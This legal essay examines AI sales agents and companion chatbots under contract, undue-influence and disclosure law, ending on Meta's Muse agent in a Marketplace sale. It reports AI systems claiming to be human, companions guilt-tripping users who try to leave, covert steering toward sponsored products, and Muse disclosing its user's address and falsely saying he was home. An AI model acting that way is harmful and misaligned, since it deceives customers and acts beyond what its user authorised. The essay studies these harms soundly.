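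Cloned voices are already much harder to spot when they only have to read a sentence. Briefly's *Humans flunk the Turing test for voices as bots get chattier* describes a study by two London universities in which people distinguished cloned voices from recordings of the real speakers only slightly better than chance. In written chat, UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* reports that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a persona.

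Customers on a real call are also not listening for a machine. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who took several minutes to realize that "Daniel", who had phoned her about property, was an AI agent. *RealityTest* (2026), a project by UK government researchers, surveyed 503 British adults and found that 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

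A customer who suspects the caller is an AI can ask, but many people don't. The researchers gave about 750 people an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the speaker was an AI. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Others asked about the speaker's life or set a test, and more than a third did not really probe.

Asking doesn't always work either. When the researchers asked the direct questions of six speech models that had been given a role but no instruction about their identity, the models admitted to being AI between 10% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. Otherwise, they evaded the question or claimed to be human. In further tests on the models that admitted it most often, a single instruction to keep quiet about being AI lowered the rate to below 30%.

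### Whether knowing still changes the answer

More recent research gives smaller effects than the 2019 experiment, though the studies differ so much that a direct comparison is risky.

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a Chinese freight platform's voice bot phoned 11,000 truck drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the bot disclosed at the start that it was a bot. Adding filler words and interjections made them 5.6% more likely to respond and 10.1% more likely to intend to accept an order. These additions helped even when the bot had disclosed what it was. The trial dates from 2022 or earlier, since an earlier version of the paper, *Chatbots in Logistics*, appeared in December 2022.

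AI callers did worse in debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese lender that randomly assigned part of its caseload of late borrowers to AI or human callers. The AI's voice was easy to recognize as a machine's. In the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with a human. Borrowers also broke promises to the AI more often. The AI followed simple scripts in these 2021–2023 calls, so some of the gap reflects its limited skill.

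Judging by the broken promises, people feel less bound by a promise made to a company's software than by one made to its staff, although both are equally binding in contract law. This matters for consent because a hidden AI can obtain a commitment that the customer takes more seriously than she would if she knew she was talking to an AI.

When people want something from a call, a voice that is openly AI seems to do little harm. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice of the two. The AI identified itself as an AI at the start of each interview, according to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*. Job offers rose by 12% with the AI, although human recruiters made every decision. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI (eWeek, *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely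 to Get an Offer*), perhaps because it was more convenient.

The recent study closest to an ordinary sale concerns written chat. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared his company's sales agent, which introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant", with human staff on 20 websites between May and September 2026. Of the visitors who engaged with the AI, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% for the staff. But visitors who dislike AI may never have opened the chat, and nobody tested the same agent without its label. The result shows that a business can sell through an AI that identifies itself, but not whether disclosure reduces sales.

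Phone calls may be different. *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust* (Willing, 2025) reports that about 4% of callers hang up on a human agent and nearly 25% hang up on an agent disclosed as AI.

Disclosure can also fail because it doesn't give people the information they need. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants recognized a chatbot as AI without any label, and the notice that reduced its influence was one about its intent to persuade them. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that people may respond to a humanlike social robot as they would to a person even when they know it is a machine. A customer who hears "I'm an AI" in a warm, hesitant voice may likewise keep responding as if to a person.

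### Is it material that the caller is an AI?

In the 2019 loan calls, the fact that the caller was a bot would easily count as material under the Restatement of contract law, because disclosing it cut sales by four fifths. A fact is material if it would influence a reasonable buyer, and many reasonable buyers prefer to discuss a loan with a person, so it doesn't matter that the customers underrated the bot.

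The newer studies suggest that the answer depends on the sale. The fact that the seller is an AI is probably material in an unexpected call about a loan, an investment or medical cover, where the customer relies on the caller's judgment and good faith, but probably not when someone opens a chat window to ask whether a helmet comes in blue.

Even in an ordinary sale, the use of AI becomes material if a customer tells a bicycle shop's AI agent that she only buys from people and it says it is a person.

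A deployer's own records could also settle the matter. Companies already test sales voices on a large scale. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 123,946 outbound chatbot calls, in which plain statements outperformed questions, and gentle or stern tones outperformed coquettish ones. A company that ran a similar test on disclosure and removed it after finding that it reduced sales would have trouble arguing in court that the use of AI was unimportant.

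### Silence and a direct lie

In the common law, a seller usually has no duty to volunteer facts. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a buyer wanted old oats and received new ones. The judges thought a seller need not correct a mistake about the age of the oats if he had done nothing to cause it.

The American Restatement is a little more generous to the buyer. Section 161 treats silence as a false statement in four situations:

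- the speaker knows that the fact would correct something he said earlier;
- he knows that it would correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, and staying silent falls short of good faith and fair dealing;
- he knows that it would correct a mistake about what a written document contains or does; or
- the other side is entitled to the fact because of a relationship of trust.

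If an AI agent gives the shop's name and describes the bicycle accurately but never says that it is an AI, its silence probably doesn't fit any of these situations. The customer may assume that a person is speaking, but the basic assumptions of the sale concern the bicycle, its condition and its price. The contract is with the shop whether a person or an AI makes the call. Silence is riskier in a call about retirement savings, where the fourth situation may apply.

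Many AI agents do more than stay silent about being AI. Section 160 treats an act that is intended or likely to keep someone from learning a fact as a statement that the fact is untrue. An invented name such as "Daniel", a story about a long day at the office or a recording of a busy call center would be hard to explain except as an attempt to pass for human. Filler words are a closer question. They make a program sound like a person, but the freight drivers responded better to them even when they knew they were talking to a bot, so a deployer has an honest reason to use them.

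The customer has a much easier case if she was told "I'm a real person." Because that is a false statement of fact, she does not need to establish a duty to speak. If the lie was fraudulent, she also does not need to prove that it was material, only that it contributed to her decision and that she was justified in believing it.

Knowledge is also easier to prove here than in the example of the bicycle's brakes. The sleeping owner didn't know what his AI agent was telling customers about the brakes, but he certainly knew that it was not human. He may not have known that it would deny being an AI. If he instructed it to stay in character as Sam from the workshop, he did know. If he gave it no instruction, the *RealityTest* results are a warning that many models won't admit to being AI, and an owner who hears such a denial in a recording and changes nothing is at least reckless.

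### The buyer who got what she paid for

A seller can reply that the customer has lost nothing. She wanted a bicycle with new brakes for $320 and she got one, so it shouldn't matter who described it to her.

An American criminal case gives this argument some support. In *United States v. Takhalov* (2016), the owners of Miami Beach nightclubs hired women to pose as tourists and bring men in to buy drinks. The Eleventh Circuit overturned wire fraud convictions because the jury should have been told that hiding the women's employment was not enough by itself to prove fraud. A man who got the drinks he ordered at the agreed price had not been defrauded merely because his companion worked for the bar.

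The U.S. Supreme Court has since weakened the argument. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won work repairing Philadelphia landmarks partly by promising to buy paint supplies from a disadvantaged business, which only passed the paperwork along. The repairs were satisfactory. The Court upheld the convictions, holding that a material lie can be federal wire fraud even if the victim loses no money.

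California's highest court reached a similar view in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), which is binding in that state. The court held that people who bought locks wrongly labeled "Made in U.S.A." could sue under the state's unfair competition law if they would not have bought them without the label, even though the locks worked. A customer who would not knowingly have bought from an AI could make the same argument.

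The seller's reply is therefore a strong defense against a claim for damages, because the tort of fraud requires a loss. Under the Restatement, cancellation generally does not require a loss, so the reply is weak there. The customer can return the bicycle and get her $320 back, but she cannot recover damages for the annoyance.

Few customers may want to undo a purchase after learning about possible manipulation by an AI. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a product with an AI's help and could keep it or take $1 instead. After they learned that the experiment was about manipulation by AI, the share who kept the product fell by only about 5 percentage points.

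### Laws that require disclosure

Contract law leaves silence mostly unpunished, and some legislatures have responded by making disclosure a duty.

| Law | Who must disclose | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot online to sell to a person in California and intends to mislead them about its identity | No fixed moment, but the notice must be clear and conspicuous | Civil penalties under the unfair competition law; buyers who lost money can seek restitution |
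| Utah's generative AI law | A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction | When the customer clearly asks; at the start for high-risk conversations in licensed occupations | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation; a court can order the business to give up its proceeds |
| Maine's chatbot law | Anyone whose chatbot could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human | No fixed moment, but the notice must be clear and conspicuous | Treated as an unfair trade practice; buyers who lost money can sue for damages and restitution |
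| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | The provider, through the system's design | At the latest at the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

California's law, in force since 2019, is the oldest and the easiest to escape. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), the bot's user must intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them. The statute specifies deception about the content of the communication, so a seller whose hidden bot describes the goods truthfully has a defense. The law also covers only bots that communicate online, which it defines in terms of websites and apps, so an ordinary phone call appears to fall outside it.

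A newer California law applies to the largest companies regardless of intent. The California Legislature's *AB 1609* (2026), which the governor approved on September 28, prohibits a large private business from representing that a customer service chatbot is a human. According to the vendor Aissist, the ban applies from 2027. These businesses must also disclose the chatbot and let customers ask for a person during business hours. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In* puts the threshold at more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the bicycle shop is far too small to be covered.

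Utah's law, as amended in 2025, relies on the customer to ask whether they are talking to an AI. That is weak protection if only 31% of people ask directly, since a question like "are you married?" is hardly a clear request for that information. But the law does prohibit the worst conduct. A shop breaks it if its AI agent answers a direct question with "I'm Sam from the workshop", whether or not anyone intended that answer.

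Maine's law, which took effect in September 2025, addresses the customer's complaint more closely than the other American statutes. It requires notice when a reasonable consumer could be misled into thinking they are talking to a human, even if the business didn't intend to deceive and the customer didn't ask. Its definition of a chatbot includes spoken conversation, but a voice too robotic to mislead a reasonable consumer needs no notice.

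Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to VoxRater, a site about AI voices. Its main duty falls on the provider that builds the AI agent. A shop that rents the agent takes on that duty only if it puts the system into service under its own name. Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which could cover a shop that clones its owner's voice. A business that waits until the end of the conversation to disclose that the caller was a bot, the tactic that worked best in 2019, may keep its sales but violates the Act's timing rule.

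No U.S. federal law imposes a comparable general duty, although the FCC's pending proposal would impose one for AI-generated calls. These laws also deal poorly with private sellers. Utah's applies to people who regularly sell to consumers, so it would not normally cover someone whose personal agent writes to a buyer in their name.

### Whether a breach undoes the sale

None of the four laws makes the contract void. American courts can refuse to enforce an agreement on grounds of public policy, but under the Restatement they can do so only if a statute provides for it or the reasons against enforcement clearly outweigh those in favor. A court is unlikely to refuse enforcement because a shop gave no notice before selling a sound bicycle. In Utah the shop might pay the state $2,500 and still keep the sale.

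California treats AI companions more strictly than sales bots. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains that people harmed by a breach of the state's companion chatbot law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but the law excludes purely business chatbots. A customer deceived by a sales bot therefore can't claim that minimum and has to show what she lost.

A breach of a disclosure law can still help the customer cancel under ordinary contract law. Under section 161, silence counts as a false statement only if it falls short of fair dealing, and a seller who was legally required to speak will find it hard to argue that his silence was fair. She would still have to convince a court that the sale rested on a basic assumption that the caller was human. In Maine she may not need the contract argument, because restitution under the unfair trade practices law would give her much the same result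 if she can show a loss.

EU law lets consumers withdraw from most purchases made by phone or online within 14 days without giving a reason, so a buyer who learns on the third day that "Sam" was software can send the bicycle back. After 14 days, she can still argue that the shop misled her by omitting something that affected her decision. EU rules on unfair commercial practices require member states to offer remedies for this, including compensation and, where relevant, ending the contract. American federal law gives no general right to withdraw from a phone sale, so an American buyer in the same position has to prove that knowing this would have mattered to her.

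## Undue influence: a 1966 resignation case applied to persuasive chatbots

A customer can know that she is talking to an AI, hear nothing false, and still agree to a purchase because the seller wore her down. Misrepresentation law and disclosure laws do not help her. Her best argument is undue influence, which lets people cancel a contract because of how the other side obtained their agreement.

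No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent exercised undue influence over someone. Judges would have to start from cases about people, and the American case that describes unfair pressure in the most useful detail is about a schoolteacher.

### The teacher who resigned

In June 1964, police in California arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. They questioned him, booked him and released him on bail. He had gone 40 hours without sleep when his district superintendent and school principal came to his apartment.

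By Odorizzi's account, the two men said they were acting in his best interests and there was no time to consult a lawyer. They told him that if he resigned immediately, the district would keep the incident quiet and he could find teaching work elsewhere. Otherwise it would suspend him, dismiss him and publicize the proceedings. He signed the day after his arrest. The criminal charges were dismissed in July, the district refused to take him back in September, and he sued.

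The trial judge dismissed the case without hearing evidence. The California Courts of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) reversed that decision. The judges described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", and divided it into two elements: a person who is unusually susceptible, and excessive pressure from the other side. The weakness can be temporary, so exhaustion or emotional anguish may be enough. They then listed seven signs that usually accompany excessive pressure:

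1. discussing the deal at an unusual or inappropriate time;
2. completing it in an unusual place;
3. insisting that the person finish the business at once;
4. stressing the harm that delay would cause;
5. using several persuaders against one person;
6. the absence of any adviser on the weaker side; and
7. telling the person that there is no time to consult an adviser or lawyer.

No single sign is decisive, but a court may find the pressure excessive when several occur together. The opinion illustrates this with a 1934 Michigan case, *Fyan v. McNutt*, in which a real estate broker and four companions woke a landowner at 1 a.m. and told her that a sale would fall through unless she immediately signed a commission agreement. Michigan's highest court held the agreement invalid.

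*Odorizzi* binds trial courts in California, and courts in other states may follow it but don't have to. The judges held only that Odorizzi's story, if true, would entitle him to cancel his resignation, and they did not decide whether it was true.

### Threats and ordinary selling

Odorizzi also claimed duress, but lost. Duress requires an unlawful or improper threat, and the district had a legal right, and even a duty, to begin dismissal proceedings. The Restatement of contract law, as reproduced by Open Casebook, treats some threats as improper, such as threats to commit a crime or to bring a lawsuit in bad faith. An AI agent that warns of a price rise tomorrow makes no such threat. A companion app that threatens to delete a subscriber's saved conversations unless he buys an upgrade comes closer, because the Restatement also includes threats that breach the duty of good faith under an existing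 contract with the victim.

At the other extreme is ordinary salesmanship, which the California judges wanted to protect. They said a woman who buys a dress on impulse can't return it just because the saleswoman used "all her wiles", and a man who buys desert land can't cancel the purchase just because the seller's glowing talk of a second Palm Springs proved wrong. They also said that courts had rarely undone a bargain won by persuasion without misrepresentation.

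Many AI sales conversations will be ordinary persuasion, like the saleswoman's. Tannenbaum summarizes a trial on a large international shopping platform in which a chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service. Customers returned goods no more often and rated them no worse. An AI can raise sales this much without leaving buyers worse off, so a court cannot infer unfair pressure from sales figures alone.

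### The relationship that the law looks for

Under section 177 of the Restatement, undue influence requires unfair persuasion plus either domination or justified trust. According to RVCC's *Real Assent*, an American textbook chapter, whether a case meets this test depends on the facts, including how unfair the bargain is and whether independent advice was available. Typical cases involve a child and an infirm parent, or a doctor and a sick patient.

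California defines undue influence more broadly. Its civil code includes taking an unfair advantage of another's weakness of mind, or a grossly oppressive advantage of their distress. Under *Odorizzi*, neither requires a relationship of trust, so a customer who has never dealt with the seller before may still have a claim.

In English law, a relationship of trust can help prove undue influence. The leading authority, binding on lower English courts, is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals about wives who had mortgaged their interest in the family home to secure their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls explained that the person alleging undue influence must normally prove it. But if she shows that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs, and that the transaction "calls for explanation", the court may infer undue influence unless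 the other party produces evidence against it.

In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, English law presumes influence, so the weaker party need not prove that she trusted the other. The court still infers abuse of that influence only if the transaction calls for explanation. Otherwise, Lord Nicholls observed, every child's Christmas present to a parent would be suspect.

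### Two invented sales

Suppose a thief takes Nora's bicycle one evening. At 11:20 p.m. she phones a bicycle shop in California, where an AI agent answers and offers her an electric bicycle for $2,900. The price will rise by $400 at midnight. She wants to ask her brother, who knows about bicycles. The agent replies that he can't help her before the price goes up, and that without a bicycle she will have trouble getting to work in the morning. She pays at 11:55.

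Walter, a 71-year-old widower, has talked to Mia, a character in a companion app, every evening for six months. Mia has already sold him voice calls for $20 a month. One night he mentions that his daughter never calls him, and then says good night. Mia replies that without the $600 "lifetime" package it won't remember this conversation, and asks him to stay a little longer. Mia has told him nothing false, and he buys the package.

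| Sign from *Odorizzi* | Nora's late-night call | Walter's companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual time | Weak, because she chose when to phone | The hour is normal, but the offer came just after he spoke of his daughter and tried to leave |
| Unusual place | Little meaning; she was at home on her own phone | Little meaning, though he was in a private chat and had not gone shopping |
| Insistence on finishing at once | Present: the midnight deadline | Present, because the offer followed his goodbye |
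| Stress on the harm of delay | Present: the higher price and the journey to work | Present: Mia will forget the conversation |
| Several persuaders | Absent | Absent |
| No adviser | Present: she could not reach her brother in time | Present, and Mia may be the only one he confides in |
| No time to consult one | Present in substance | Absent; Mia did not mention advice |

Timing still matters when the seller is a chatbot, though the hour itself matters less. A midnight purchase is unremarkable on a shop line that answers all night, but the California judges cared about timing because of how it could affect the person. One of their examples was *Moore v. Moore*, in which relatives persuaded a pregnant widow to sign away her share of her husband's estate a day or two after his funeral. The court inferred that they had chosen the moment because of her grief. In Walter's case, the company's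 design documents might show directly whether it timed its offers to reach people when they were vulnerable. If the software makes its most expensive offers after users mention loneliness, someone chose that trigger or left it in place after testing.

Where the persuasion happens has lost most of its value as a sign of undue influence, because people now buy almost everything at home. The presence of several persuaders is also hard to apply as a sign. The superintendent and the principal outnumbered Odorizzi in his own apartment, whereas Nora could have hung up on a single voice. A lawyer could argue that software that never tires and can answer any objection is equivalent to a team. That analogy is weak if the software adds accurate information, because the doctrine permits convincing a customer's judgment with more good reasons.

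Nora would probably lose. Her distress was mild compared with Odorizzi's, a sale deadline is a common sales tactic, and outside California she would also have to show domination by, or a relationship of trust with, a shop she had just phoned. Her case would be stronger if the AI agent had phoned her. The Telemarketing Sales Rule generally forbids sales calls to people's homes before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. without their prior consent.

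The shop could easily remove most of the remaining doubt. The judges in *Odorizzi* said the district could have acted properly by meeting during business hours, explaining the options, and letting the teacher consult anyone he wished and answer the next day. An AI agent can hold a price until noon and email the offer to Nora's brother.

### Whether trust in software counts

Walter's claim depends more on the relationship, which the law describes in terms meant for two people. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, note that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas AI systems have no feelings and pursue purposes that humans define.

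The human purposes offer a way around the problem. Walter's contract is with the company, and under the tool theory of attribution, Mia's words are the company's. If the company employed a man to befriend customers by letter and sell to them, it could not defend the sales by pointing out that the customers trusted him and had barely heard of the company. The same should apply when the company uses software to write the letters.

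The court would not need to find a bad motive either. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), an English case that Lord Nicholls discussed, a woman gave almost all her property to the religious order she had joined. The judges thought the order's influence could have entitled her to recover what remained of it, although they accepted that its superior had not acted selfishly. Walter would therefore largely avoid the problem of finding a person who knew, which makes fraud so hard to prove against a deployer. The woman lost because she waited about six years after leaving the order, so Walter should complain soon after he stops using the app.

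The remaining question is whether his trust was justified. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives are set by the deploying organization. A judge who took that view could hold that nobody is justified in expecting a salesperson to put the customer's welfare first. *Odorizzi* gives this some support, because the court declined to find a relationship of trust between an employer and an employee negotiating his departure.

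Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, takes the opposite view. Companies now market AI systems as advisors, therapists and companions, and Marks argues that this marketing cultivates the trust and vulnerability that fiduciary law has always required. A fiduciary must put another person's interests first. Replika, one of the best-known apps, has advertised itself as "The AI companion who cares", and a promise like that makes it hard for a company to argue that its customer was foolish to believe it.

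I would expect courts to separate the two kinds of AI agent on this ground.

A shop's sales agent openly acts for the seller, as the saleswoman with the dress did. A companion that has asked about Walter's day for six months is closer to the friend or carer in the older cases, especially if he is frail. Knowing that Mia is software may not protect him much. Berzuk and colleagues cite research linking one-sided emotional bonds, like those people form with television characters, to impulse buying.

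*Stealing Hearts & Data* (2026), an American law article, describes an extreme example of trust in a chatbot. A retired man who had suffered from confusion since a stroke set out to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot created by Meta, after it repeatedly assured him that it was real. He fell on the way and died of his injuries. He had bought nothing, so undue influence over a contract was not at issue.

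In England, the small size of Walter's purchases would be a separate difficulty. A $20 subscription does not call for explanation, and the presumption traditionally concerns trust in financial matters. If he had spent $9,000 in a year from a small pension, the total might well call for explanation, but a court would have to decide whether to consider the payments together. The English presumption is therefore poorly suited to companion apps, which earn their money in small amounts.

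Sometimes the persuader and the seller are different companies, as when a general assistant recommends another firm's product. Section 177 protects an innocent seller, as the rule on a third party's false statements does, but not a seller that had reason to know of the undue influence. Lexplug's *Russo v. Miller*, a student summary of a Maine case, describes buyers who used undisclosed agents to persuade a woman with a history of psychiatric illness to sell land for far too little. The court let her cancel the sale. A seller that pays an assistant's provider to promote its goods would likewise struggle to claim that it was innocent.

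Claimants have so far relied on legal claims other than undue influence. *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, 2026) reports that people suing over chatbots that allegedly worsened mental health crises rely on negligence and product liability. Those claims offer damages for an injury, whereas undue influence mainly offers the chance to undo a transaction.

### How well AI persuades

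Research on AI persuasion is relevant to the second element in *Odorizzi*, excessive pressure, but most of it measures how often people changed their minds rather than whether the method was fair.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 written conversations. On British political questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

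The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. A voice agent can't speak 294 words in a second, so the result may not carry over to Nora's phone call. If the information is accurate, persuading people with more of it looks like legitimate argument.

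Hidden persuasion had much less effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 regular users to three groups. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The subject never came up for 40% of the covert group, even with prompts that encouraged economic topics.

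That result is reassuring about general assistants, but less so about shops and companion apps, where the company controls when an offer appears. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote those books. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, 40.7% picked a sponsored book, and few people noticed the steering.

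### Steering money and resisting goodbyes

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In the financial task, participants divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read cards that favored one fund, and others talked to an AI with a hidden goal of promoting it. The AI changed more people's minds than the cards did, and people who talked to it were more likely to stake a small bonus on their choice.

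Explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, made no significant difference to either result. In the political conversations, where the researchers counted these tactics, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained one when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A court therefore couldn't tell from the outcome alone whether the AI's methods were fair, and would have to read the conversation.

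A smaller trial with 233 participants, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), found that people who talked to manipulative AI agents were more likely than those who talked to a neutral one to shift towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. The scenarios were hypothetical.

The evidence closest to Walter's case comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They used an AI to play the user and sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular companion apps. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, such as guilt, a hint of something still to tell, or a refusal to let the user go. The sixth, a wellness app, never did this, so resisting goodbyes is a design choice that a company can avoid.

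The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.23. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, not enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave.

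People who keep typing while insisting that they want to leave are a fair example of a will under pressure. But these participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, nobody tried to sell them anything, and most left within two minutes. No one has tested whether the same tactic would sell a $600 package to someone who has been attached to a chatbot for six months, and it would be hard to test ethically.

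None of these experiments can establish whether a particular buyer consented freely. In the e-book data, if the chatbot's pitch put nobody off sponsored books, about 22 of every 61 people who chose one after hearing it would have done so anyway, so the pitch accounts for roughly 63% of those choices. For the chatbot that hid its intent, the same calculation gives 45%. A court that asked only whether persuasion had probably changed the buyer's choice would therefore side with the average buyer who heard the open pitch but not with the average buyer whose chatbot hid its intent, even though hiding it seems less fair. Judges need evidence about the individual, such as the transcript, the buyer's state at the time and what the buyer did afterwards.

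### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI is built mainly around this idea. Undue influence, however, does not require concealment, since Odorizzi knew exactly who was pressing him and why.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The bans apply only if the system aims to materially distort the person's behavior, or has that effect, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

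The harm threshold excludes most sales. Nora, for example, has a usable bicycle at a price many people pay. Walter has a better argument if his spending grows, because the Act's introductory recitals mention harm that accumulates over time. Age is also one of the listed vulnerabilities. Loneliness is not, though a lawyer could try to fit it under a person's social situation. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately counted outcomes well short of significant harm, so their results do not show that the system they tested would breach Article 5.

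Article 5 also contains no rule about contracts, so a regulator could fine the company while Walter's purchase stood, unless national law let him cancel it. Rida notes that the usual European grounds for cancelling a contract still apply, including duress through abuse of dependency, which might arise where people can only reach a service through an AI assistant. The EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive interfaces that impair free choice, but only on online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so it does not cover an ordinary shop's own chat window.

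### Unfair commercial practices in the EU and Britain

Consumer law fits both invented sales better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states apply through their own laws, prohibits aggressive practices, including undue influence. It defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The practice must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Courts must consider its timing, location and persistence, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

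This list resembles the one in *Odorizzi*, but it is better for the consumer because it requires neither a relationship of trust nor significant harm. When a practice foreseeably affects a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, courts judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. The maker of an app aimed at isolated older people could not defend it by showing that a typical 30-year-old would have logged off.

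Article 5 does not apply in the United Kingdom, so *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026), an article in a British law journal, examines whether contracts that people sign under AI manipulation would be valid there. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 partly answers this question for consumers. Its rules on unfair practices, which took effect in April 2025, prohibit aggressive practices in terms close to the EU's. The Act also recognises that a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable, which could cover a recent bereavement.

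Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* considers four scenarios involving AI assistants and companions and finds significant gaps in the law. The gaps are narrower when the harm is a purchase. Older British regulations, which the government kept in force when the 2024 Act took effect, let a consumer undo many contracts within 90 days if an aggressive practice was a significant factor in the decision and the product can still be rejected. In Britain, Walter could use that right without proving that he trusted Mia or that the price called for explanation. He would still have to show that the company's pressure, not just his fondness for the character, led him to buy.

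## A personal agent that sold its user's keyboard: Meta's Muse

In September 2026, a man in Toronto let an AI agent answer messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. The agent agreed to a low price, gave the buyer the seller's address, and said he was at home when he was out. In the earlier cases, customers complained about a company's software, but here the complaint came from the person who had deployed the agent, a private individual using Meta's software.

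If a human friend had done the same things, lawyers would have turned to agency law, which fits some parts of the Toronto sale well and others badly.

### The evening of the pickup

Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that people use through a chat much like a text thread, and that runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. It keeps working after the user closes the app.

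The seller, Matt Robb, makes online videos reviewing consumer technology and tried Muse "like a guinea pig" to avoid some bargaining, according to the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) reports that he entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. Muse then negotiated with a buyer and arranged a visit.

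Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives the times:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9:15 p.m. | The buyer reaches Robb's building and messages several times. Nobody comes down. |
| 9:27 p.m. | A reply from Robb's account says "Yep I'm here!" |
| 9:38 p.m. | The buyer leaves without the keyboard and gives Robb a negative rating. |
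| Late that night | Muse tells Robb what happened. It has already apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try another day. |

The times come from Muse's own message to Robb, which he posted as a screenshot. An AI agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, but the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, which is consistent with those times.

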